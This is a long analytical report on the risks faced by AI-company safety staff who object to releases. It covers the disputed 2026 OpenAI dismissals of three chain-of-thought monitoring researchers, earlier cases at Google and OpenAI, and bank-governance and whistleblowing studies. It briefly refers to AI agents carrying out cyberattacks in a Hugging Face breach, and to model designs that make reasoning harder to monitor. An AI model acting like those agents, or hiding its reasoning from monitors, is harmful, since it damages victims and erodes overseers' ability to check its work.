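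The later postponement is unusual because it came before the model existed. But Amodei, the chief executive, was publicly arguing for a slower pace at about the same time. The Responsible Scaling Officer has no need to test whether the policy gives the officer a veto when the chief executive wants to wait.

There is less evidence on Meta. Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He said this while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had an interest in presenting Meta as careful without one. He also controls the company, so his remark doesn't show whether a safety employee could have delayed the model against his wishes.

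### Refusals that nobody reported

We can't calculate a success rate for objections from these cases, because many refusals never become public, and some of those probably succeeded. If a head of safety tells a product team in March that a model isn't ready, and the team spends April fixing it, journalists have no cancelled launch to discover. The most effective safety officers may leave almost no public trace, in which case the record would make objections look less effective than they are.

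Failed objections can also stay hidden. Employees owe their companies confidentiality, and warnings that executives ignored usually become newsworthy only after an accident. Without the Hugging Face breach, the two employees' emails might never have reached the New York Times. Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, said that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising such concerns. If Korbak is right, some objections never reach executives.

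The sources are biased because companies announce the stops that make them look responsible, while frustrated employees tell reporters about warnings that failed to stop a release. OpenAI dominates both lists partly because it had the most serious known incidents and partly because so many of its staff have spoken to the press. A company with few known overrides may have listened to its safety staff or kept its disputes private.

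## What has happened to AI safety staff who objected?

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in separate meetings, all at 2 p.m. All three had publicly expressed alarm about AI or about OpenAI's work on it. OpenAI and the researchers still disagree about whether they were fired for mishandling information or for pressing for more safety. Much of what happened is now public, but not enough to settle that dispute.

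The three did research, investigated an accident and argued with their superiors. None is known to have had to approve or refuse a launch, unlike the head of safety in the hospital example. But colleagues who have to approve launches saw what happened to the three, and may now think refusing is riskier than they had assumed.

### What the three researchers were working on

Korbak and Balesni specialised in monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer or act. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, they led a paper that urged the industry to keep such monitoring possible. Wang, a co-author, had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. At OpenAI she helped run the programme that writes safety cases. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. A petition for pacing gathered 394 signatures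 from OpenAI employees.

All three spoke freely in public. According to the AI commentator Zvi, Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone.

In the summer of 2026, AI researchers were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, drafted a proposal asking companies not to adopt them. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel, and by August he and several colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed theirs with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy. The Wall Street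 Journal reported these details in an article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app. People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak argued that METR would get too little access.

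### The leak inquiry and the phones

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was looking for the source of the leak.

OpenAI's security team then called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. They found that some of the phones' owners had set messages to Greenblatt to disappear after a time. The simultaneous meetings followed about a week later, on 1 October according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

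Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. The three researchers say they never shared OpenAI's secrets with anyone outside the company, and that the article damaged their efforts to get several companies to agree to limits on such designs.

### The reasons each side gives

Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He received no written explanation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Each of the three describes a different stated reason:

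| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way, through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a normal security precaution |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
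| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and she had asked the company to remove it |

Wang's account is the most detailed. She says she asked the IT department to end her access to the executive's messages nearly a year earlier, but it never did, and her phone mixed them with her own. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's safety bodies, adds that she told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. The spokeswoman may have meant that Wang did something wrong with what she read, but OpenAI has not publicly said so, and Wang says she shared none of it.

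OpenAI's own explanation is broader and vaguer. On 9 October, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", in a statement reproduced by Financial Express. The company told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, KJZZ reported. It also described a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that using Signal was not approved but wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

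OpenAI had good reason to worry about its secrets. Less than two weeks after the dismissals, the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*. Other companies also guard their model designs. Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff access similar to its own employees', but told employees not to discuss model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks. If one of the three did pass on such details, even a company that welcomed criticism might have dismissed that person.

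### What both sides accept and what outsiders cannot check

Both sides agree that OpenAI ran an investigation into sensitive information, dismissed all three at about the same time and objected to some of their contacts outside the company. Korbak doesn't deny using disappearing messages, and OpenAI doesn't deny that he was its contact for METR or that Wang originally had permission to use the inbox.

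Most of the evidence that could decide the matter is private. OpenAI has not described the wider breach of trust, and outsiders can't see the internal policies that applied in August and September. The disappearing messages make it harder for both sides to prove their case, because neither OpenAI nor the person who wrote a deleted message can show what it contained. Korbak and colleagues also mention rumours about a shared memo to the board, but they say OpenAI never put that allegation to them.

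Both accounts could be partly true. The three researchers write that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak could have followed his team's customs in good faith while breaking a rule as the security department understood it. A manager already tired of his criticism might then have treated the breach as a firing offence, though he would have forgiven it in someone else.

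Pretext is hard to prove. Even if OpenAI published evidence that Korbak had broken a rule, that wouldn't show the company had dismissed him for that reason. A better test would be whether OpenAI kept on an employee who had used Signal in the same way but never criticised the company, though only OpenAI has the records to check. Balesni seems unsure of the motive. After the Journal's report, he wrote that part of him hoped it was just "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

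### The letter and what followed

On 8 October, the three published their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to stop making its models harder to monitor, to support open discussion between its researchers and outside experts, and to keep its promise to embed outside auditors. They also wanted written rules on how staff may work with outside experts, so that staff would know what was allowed.

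The three did not ask for their jobs back. OpenAI's research leaders answered that they agreed on the need for outside assessors and on preserving the ability to monitor models. The day before the letter was published, an internal memo had said the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. Agreeing was easy because OpenAI had already promised much of what the three asked for. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI signed agreements in November with four outside evaluators, including METR. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the three regard the terms as a retreat from what Altman pledged in September.

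In their first interview, on 23 October, Korbak and Balesni repeated their accusation that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests (Roose and Newton, 2026, *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*). In their letter to Altman on 29 October, Casar and other House Democrats asked what information the three fired researchers had shared, with whom, and why sharing it justified dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November.

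No reply from OpenAI is public. The lawmakers belong to the minority party in the House, so they can't force the company to answer. Congressman Greg Casar's office said that when he wrote about the summer's security incidents, he found OpenAI's response inadequate and called its unwillingness to provide the information "deeply concerning". By then, Congress had sent AI companies several letters but had held no hearing and issued no subpoena, The Next Web reported in August.

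None of the three appears to have sued OpenAI. California sued the company in November, but over its agents' cyberattacks, not the dismissals. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that puts growth above safety. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, even an official with subpoena power has struggled to learn what happened inside the company.

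There is no public record of what happened to the three researchers' equity. OpenAI's 2024 promise should protect whatever had vested, and the researchers would normally have lost the rest. Wang returned to OpenAI in 2025, and Korbak and Balesni joined that year at the earliest, so none of them can have been there for two years. On an ordinary four-year vesting schedule, more than half of each person's first grant would have been unvested.

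### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Google had a similar dispute in December 2020 with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team. She had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics about the harms of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Google told her to withdraw the paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru replied with a list of conditions and said that if Google couldn't meet them, she would agree a date to leave. She also wrote to a group of colleagues to criticise how the company treated women and minorities.

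Google took Gebru's reply as a resignation and ended her employment at once, citing an email she had sent to colleagues as conduct unfit for a manager. She says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, said her paper ignored relevant work and that she had submitted it too late for a proper review. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest, but the company didn't reinstate her.

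Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, ran an automated search of her own work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The company locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and dismissed her the following month. It said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about discrimination and Gebru's dismissal.

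Her case shows the risk of trying to prove a pretext. The proof is usually in the employer's files, and copying them can give the employer a valid reason for dismissal. The head of safety would face the same problem if she wanted to keep her hospital memo after losing her job.

### Aschenbrenner and Beiermeister at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he had shown three outside researchers a harmless brainstorming document for feedback. He had also sent board members a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its technology. He says the company told him the memo was a large part of why it fired him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

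By Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI also disliked how he had talked to outsiders about AI policy. Zvi writes in *OpenAI #8* that several dozen former colleagues confirmed such conversations were normal there. If so, the rules Aschenbrenner broke were as unclear as those Korbak describes two years later. In both cases, OpenAI objected to contact with other researchers, which is an ordinary part of research but also an easy way for secrets to leak.

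OpenAI may have learned from firing Aschenbrenner to give fewer details about why it dismisses people. Zvi suggests that the company looked worse because it told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done. People can check a specific reason, so a careful employer has a motive to say only that it has lost trust in someone.

Ryan Beiermeister's case is harder to compare with these. She was OpenAI's vice president of product policy and opposed "adult mode", a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), the campaign group Demand Progress's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says she had warned that the plan would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a period of leave, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who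 Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*.

OpenAI's stated reason for firing Beiermeister was that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination. She told the Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false", according to *OpenAI policy exec who opposed chatbot's "adult mode" reportedly fired* (Ropek, 2026). The company said that her departure was unrelated to anything she had raised at work. Employers have to take such complaints seriously whatever the accused person thinks of a product, and they usually keep the evidence private to protect the person who complained. Outsiders therefore know when she objected and when she lost her job, but very little about any connection between the two.

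### Leaving instead

Many safety staff who disagree with their company leave before it has any reason to dismiss them. By May 2024, Transformer had counted eight people with known concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI. Two of them, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, had reportedly been fired, and most of the others had resigned.

Jan Leike was the most senior of the eight apart from Ilya Sutskever, with whom he led the Superalignment team. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities and had finally "reached a breaking point". Part of his complaint was that the team was struggling to get enough computing power for its research, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's supply. A company can weaken its safety staff by limiting their resources, without overruling or dismissing anyone.

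Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with an open letter. He planned to write and perhaps study poetry. In the letter, he warned that the world was in peril from several crises, including AI, and wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not name a model or decision that he thought Anthropic had got wrong. The letter is evidence that he felt pressure to set aside what mattered most, but not that anyone overrode him on a particular risk.

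Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 had a clearer trigger. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach shocked him, and days later he left, warning publicly that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. The size of the grant he gave up isn't public. If it matched the $4.8 million example used earlier, his first shares, worth $600,000, would have vested had he stayed two more months.

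Coxon's warning spread widely, and within days Amodei and Altman both endorsed pacing. They may already have been moving toward that position, since the petition dated from July and the Hugging Face breach had alarmed many people. Still, Coxon probably influenced the public debate more by leaving than he would have by staying at a company where he had worked for only four months.

The head of safety has much less to gain by resigning on Tuesday. A public resignation might embarrass the company into delaying the launch, but she would lose the power to withhold her signature, and confidentiality terms could stop her from explaining what she found in the hospital tests. Resigning makes more sense for someone who objects to the company's whole direction than for someone trying to stop one release.

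Some safety staff leave for reasons other than protest, so counting every departure as an objection would exaggerate the conflict. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over its safety research after Leike left, then moved to Anthropic in August 2024. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, the work of making models do what people intend, and return to hands-on research. Channel 24's *OpenAI продовжує трясти* reports that he also said OpenAI's leaders had been keen to invest in alignment.

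### When the company closes the team

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It closed the team in May 2024, the same week Leike and Sutskever left, and said it would integrate the work more deeply into its other research. Ten people, not counting administrative and communications staff, had contributed to a December 2023 announcement about the team's grants. Transformer found that only three of them were still at the company.

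The same thing happened on a smaller scale in February 2026, when OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team after about sixteen months. The company had created the team of six or seven people in September 2024 to help staff and the public understand its mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. It moved the members to other jobs, and the leader, Joshua Achiam, became its "chief futurist". OpenAI described the change as routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. Its disputed closure of the preparedness team followed in July.

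Employees who move to another team keep their salaries, and their shares continue to vest. A contract that protected the head of safety from dismissal would not prevent such a move unless it also protected her post. She could lose the twelve people who run her tests and be put under a manager from the product side without being dismissed. Such changes can be justified, for example to bring safety researchers closer to the people who train a model. But the company decides when to reorganise, and a team that expects to be broken up has less reason to start an argument that will take a year to win.

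Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI felt a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

### What employees tell interviewers

Academic studies describe less dramatic experiences than the dismissals because they also include people who stayed in their jobs. Rakova, Yang, Cramer and Chowdhury interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many described companies that acted mainly after bad press or other outside pressure, and ethics work that depended on individual employees' initiative.

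*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila, 2023) draws on interviews with about 25 technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into products. They struggled to get attention when colleagues were focused on launches, and their companies rewarded measurable results, but theirs were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. As a result, people who raised an ethical problem took a large personal risk, especially if they came from a marginalised group.

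*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and Herbsleb, 2023) covers a wider range of jobs, drawing on a survey of 115 software workers and interviews with 21 across five continents. Most participants could identify what troubled them, but their insecure positions and their employers' incentives limited what they could do about it. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns. Training staff to spot ethical problems would therefore not help much by itself.

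These samples are small, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk to a researcher. The studies also deal mostly with fairness, privacy and military uses rather than dangerous abilities in the most advanced models, and their subjects rarely had millions of dollars in unvested shares. We can't use them to estimate how often AI companies punish safety staff. But the workers describe the same pressures as Leike and Kokotajlo, and unlike those two, they had little reason to defend a public decision to quit.

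In November 2026, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Some insiders wanted new training to stop, and employees feared that their leaders would put profit first, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". The employees were anonymous and may have feared for their jobs, but their duty of confidentiality would have been a reason to hide their names even at the most tolerant employer.

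### Critics who kept their jobs

The formula for a single objection used an invented 10% chance that a company dismisses someone who objects. The public cases aren't enough to estimate the real chance. They include a few people who objected and lost their jobs, but nobody has counted those who objected and kept theirs.

Even the count of dismissals is incomplete. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov at the same time, and when Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported it, it was unclear what either had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later told his side at length and became well known, but far less is public about Izmailov's case, so it is impossible to tell whether he had objected to anything. Other employees may have signed a severance agreement and left without being named in the press. Dismissals for objecting could also be overcounted, because a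 researcher fired for a real leak has a strong incentive to describe himself as a whistleblower.

Many known critics kept their jobs. OpenAI dismissed Wang, but no report suggests that it dismissed the other 393 employees who signed the petition for pacing. Korbak and Balesni had also criticised the company openly before their dismissal. OpenAI can fairly cite this as evidence that it tolerates dissent. Its research leaders said they had "championed" the three researchers' voices, and Korbak's post about being allowed to complain partly supports this.

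The views of OpenAI's remaining staff are harder to establish. Korbak's claim that they are now afraid to speak up is second-hand. Zvi observed soon after the dismissals that people still at OpenAI had not commented on them publicly. They may have been frightened, or they may have known more about the investigation and thought the company was right.

The petition is also a poor guide to what would happen to the head of safety. OpenAI could not dismiss 394 people without severely disrupting its own work, and signing a general appeal did not delay any product. If she refuses to approve the hospital model, she alone will be delaying her colleagues' Thursday launch.

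## Do pay and reporting lines change outcomes in other companies?

Researchers have much more data on pay and reporting lines at banks and other listed companies than at AI companies, partly because listed companies must disclose what they pay their top executives. The closest counterpart to an AI company's head of safety is a bank's chief risk officer, who oversees risk across the bank and may have to restrain traders whose bonuses depend on taking risks.

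Most of this research has trouble separating cause from correlation. A cautious bank may give its risk officer more power and also make safer loans. Its losses will then be small, but the risk officer may have had little to do with that.

### The rank and pay of bank risk officers

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007. They used the banks' filings to build a yearly index of the strength of each bank's risk management from 1994 to 2009. Four of its six parts concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether that person is an executive officer, whether they are among the bank's five best-paid executives, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two cover the financial experience of the directors on the risk committee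 and how often the committee meets.

The main measure of danger is "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The table shows how results differed when the index was one standard deviation higher (a sizeable but not extreme gap), after allowing for bank size, capital and other features.

| Outcome | Years | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
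| Tail risk | 2007–08 | Between banks | 10.6% lower |
| Return on assets | 2007–08 | Between banks | 89.2% higher |
| Annual share return | 2007–08 | Between banks | 41.6% higher |
| Tail risk | 1995–2010 | Between banks | 5.4% lower |
| Tail risk | 1995–2010 | Each bank with itself over time | 13.2% lower |

The average fall on the worst days was 4.7%, so a 13.2% reduction would bring it down to about 4.1%. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on the size of the crisis figures, which compare different banks and don't apply to calmer years. Outside the crisis, banks with a higher index earned no better or worse share returns, so investors apparently rewarded strong risk management only during the crisis.

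Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the influence of a permanently cautious culture, but not of a change in attitude. After a bad loss, for example, a bank might promote its risk officer and sell its riskiest assets in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore looked at how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia. They reasoned that a bank might copy its peers whatever its own appetite for risk. Differences in risk management predicted from the peers' behaviour were still associated with lower tail risk in later years.

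This test is only partly convincing. Banks of similar size may share regulators and lines of business, so whatever changed the peers' behaviour could also have affected a bank's risk directly. The peers' behaviour was also a fairly weak predictor in the longer sample, with an F-statistic of 9.2; researchers usually want at least 10. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changes in risk appetite cannot explain the whole result.

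They also found that banks with large losses in 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade than other banks, and did not strengthen it any faster. A serious accident may therefore raise a safety officer's standing less than expected. OpenAI tightened its rules after the Hugging Face breach, but it is too early to know whether the changes will last.

There is less evidence on pay alone. Banks disclosed the risk officer's pay only if he was among the five best-paid executives, as he was in 20.5% of the yearly observations. For most of the rest, Ellul and Yerramilli had to assume that he earned slightly less than the fifth-best-paid executive. When they separated his relative pay from the quality of board oversight, higher relative pay before the crisis went with higher profits during it, but lower tail risk and fewer bad loans went mainly with better oversight. When they compared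 each bank with itself over time, neither pay nor oversight was clearly linked to tail risk.

Ellul and Yerramilli cite supporting evidence from Keys and colleagues (2009), who found fewer defaults at mortgage lenders where the risk manager received a larger share of top executives' pay. But their own pay ratio leaves out the risk officer's shares and options, so at most it supports giving a head of safety a salary that reflects her seniority. It doesn't support paying her more in equity.

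### Reporting to the board or the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared banks' reporting lines in 2006 with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Among the 85 banks with enough information, those whose risk officer reported to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher than otherwise similar banks. Where the officer reported to the chief executive, returns were about 28 points lower. These are very large differences, given that the average bank in this group lost 26%.

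These results depend on very few banks. Only seven had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one of the seven beat expectations by 70 points because it owned few mortgages, it would raise the group's average by 10 points. The main calculation also estimated the influence of 16 features from 85 banks. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test whether careful banks were simply more likely to have their risk officer report to the board.

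One detail, the high rank of the risk officers in both groups, does favour their explanation. All six who reported to the chief executive sat on their bank's executive board, as did five of the seven who reported to the directors, yet the two groups' banks fared very differently. In the full sample of 372 banks, having a risk officer on the executive board made no clear difference to returns.

The results for risk committees suggest that how often a committee meets matters more than whether a bank has one. In the sample of 85, banks with a committee did worse than those without one, but each additional meeting in 2006 was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On these figures, a bank with a committee did better than one without only if the committee met at least seven times a year, and the average was about four.

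Reporting to directors may not help if the directors want growth. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent boards did no better in the financial crisis and sometimes did worse. They suggest that boards had pushed banks to take risks that shareholders welcomed at the time. A head of safety who reported to such a board instead of the chief executive would still face pressure to launch.

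### Appointing a risk officer because the law requires it

A change in US law made it easier for researchers to isolate cause and effect. From 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to set up a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. Some banks already had them. The others presumably added them only because they had to, so their own caution is less likely to explain any change in risk.

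*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared changes in risk at banks that the law forced to act with changes at banks that already complied. It also compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it, assuming the two groups were otherwise alike.

Neither comparison showed that a risk committee or a risk officer reduced risk. One gave weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased it. Banks did become less risky after the law passed, but these appointments do not seem to have been the reason. A later journal version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, reports the same result. Banks also used the word "risk" more often in their annual reports, an average of 322 times in 2015 compared with 170 in 2005. According to *Impact of Risk Oversight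 Functions on Bank Risk*, a summary by Drexel LeBow, the business school of one of the researchers, the increase was unrelated to the required appointments.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues mention even less encouraging work by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. Pernell and her colleagues attribute this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks. Having a head of safety could have the same effect on an AI company's executives, even if they seldom follow her advice.

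Ellul and Yerramilli's result could still hold, because they measured how much standing a risk officer had, and a bank that appoints one only to satisfy the law can give that officer a junior rank and little influence. The forced appointments are also a small sample, and other parts of the same law may have hidden a modest effect. But they are the strongest test of causation in this banking research, and they suggest that creating the post of safety officer will not by itself make an AI company safer.

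### Highly paid company lawyers

High pay may show that a risk officer has influence, but it may also give him a reason to keep the chief executive happy. Hopkins, Maydew and Venkatachalam (2015), in *Corporate general counsel and financial reporting quality*, looked for this effect among general counsel, the chief company lawyers whose duties include stopping colleagues from breaking the law. Companies whose general counsel was among their five best-paid officers had lower-quality financial reports and more aggressive accounting, including in the money they set aside for lawsuits.

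Ellul and Yerramilli treated almost the same fact, a place among the five best-paid executives, as a sign of strong risk management. Both results can be right, because a lawyer whose pay resembles the chief executive's may share an interest in reporting good profits, while a bank's risk officer may use high rank to resist the chief executive. The causation could also be reversed in the lawyers' case, since a company with aggressive accounts and many lawsuits has good reason to hire an expensive lawyer. A powerful lawyer is not always a bad sign, as Kwak and colleagues (2012) link the involvement of general counsel to more accurate company forecasts.

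What the head of safety's pay depends on may matter more than how much she earns. A high fixed salary would give her standing without a direct financial stake in Thursday's launch. This is a plausible interpretation of the banking study and the lawyers' study, but neither compared fixed pay with equity for people of the same rank.

### Stock options and silence about false accounts

An option loses value faster than a share when the price falls. Suppose an employee has an option to buy shares at $20 when they trade at $30. If exposing a fraud cuts the price by 40%, to $18, the shares keep 60% of their value, but she would gain nothing by using the option. Anyone with many such options has a strong reason to hope that the fraud stays hidden.

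*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined 663 US companies that shareholders had sued over false financial reports between 1996 and 2011. Fortune (2017) reports that the companies issued 14% more stock options during the periods of alleged misreporting. Their grants to ordinary employees averaged 2.49% of all shares, compared with 1.62% at similar companies. Among the sued companies, those that granted more options to ordinary employees were more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations.

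Call and colleagues conclude that options discourage whistleblowing, but they could not observe anyone deciding to keep quiet. Their findings could have other explanations. A company with an inflated share price may find options a cheap way to pay staff, and its employees may sincerely believe in its success. In a published discussion of their paper, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan called the evidence intriguing but "largely circumstantial". The sample also contains only companies that somebody eventually sued, so it would miss any frauds that options kept hidden permanently.

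*Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) offers partial support for the idea that pay affects company outcomes. In the study, when ordinary employees' options increased, companies did more to manage their reported profits through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Cash shortages and overvalued shares did not explain the pattern, which was weaker where outsiders monitored the company more closely.

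This result may be more relevant to AI companies than the one on fraud, because such decisions are usually legal. Similarly, an engineer can shorten a round of safety tests to meet a launch date without falsifying anything, and each decision may look reasonable on its own.

The type of equity affects how far these results apply. If Anthropic's shares fell by 40% from their issue price, its early 52-cent options would lose about 40% of their value, much as ordinary shares would. OpenAI and Anthropic staff have far more money at stake than most employees in these studies, but each dollar of shares or early options loses less on bad news than a dollar of newly granted options.

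Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) found that stock without restrictions on its sale makes whistleblowing less likely, which fits Friebel and Guriev's model of managers who can sell early. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* cites this finding, but it also gives the argument that if owning shares makes people more careful, executives who own them should be more willing to report fraud.

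The experience of bank chief executives suggests that companies should not rely on long-term shareholdings alone. According to Aebi and colleagues, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found that banks whose chief executives had more of their pay in equity did no better in the financial crisis, and perhaps did worse. These executives had not sold their shares beforehand, and they lost huge sums. Their shares gave them a reason to avoid disaster, but they did not see it coming. Shares may likewise make a head of safety careful only about dangers she already believes in.

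### What happens to employees who speak up

The best-known figure on retaliation comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), a study of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed just under a fifth of the cases. Of the employees whom researchers could identify, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties change significantly, according to Fulcrum Inquiry (2007), which quotes an earlier version of the study.

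That figure covers a few dozen people at most, all of whom had exposed a large fraud and become known by name. It also relies on their own allegations. A 2011 survey of American workers, reported in a CFA Institute article, found far less retaliation. Of those surveyed, 45% had seen wrongdoing, 65% of those had reported it, and 22% of those who reported it said they had suffered retaliation.

This means about 29 in 100 workers reported wrongdoing, and six of them said their employers had punished them for it. Another 16 saw wrongdoing and stayed silent. About seven of these gave fear of retaliation as a reason, roughly as many as said they had been punished.

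Neither 82% nor 22% can replace the invented 10% chance of dismissal in the formula for a single objection, because both include milder penalties and the survey covers all kinds of misconduct in all kinds of jobs. An ordinary disagreement over test results may carry much less risk than exposing a fraud. Better estimates would require following a large group of objectors for years. Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos attempted this in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, using court records, a professional networking site and background checks to follow up to 1,168 people who had sued companies for allegedly defrauding the government.

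### Making it cheaper to lose a job

If fear of dismissal keeps people quiet, they should speak up more when losing a job costs them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this by studying large increases in unemployment benefits, after which employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, which suggests that many of the extra complaints were justified.

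The increase was concentrated at companies where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations or weak internal controls, so fear of dismissal is a more convincing explanation than a general rise in complaints. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos also report evidence that higher benefits had not made the workplaces worse. Benefits may still rise alongside other changes in a local economy, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomized trial, but stronger than a comparison between companies that chose their own policies.

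A summary of the research, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that complaints would rise by 36.9% if a law completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs. This extrapolates well beyond what the researchers observed, since unemployment benefits replace only part of a lost wage. If the estimate is roughly right, job protection would substantially increase complaints, but some employees would still stay silent.

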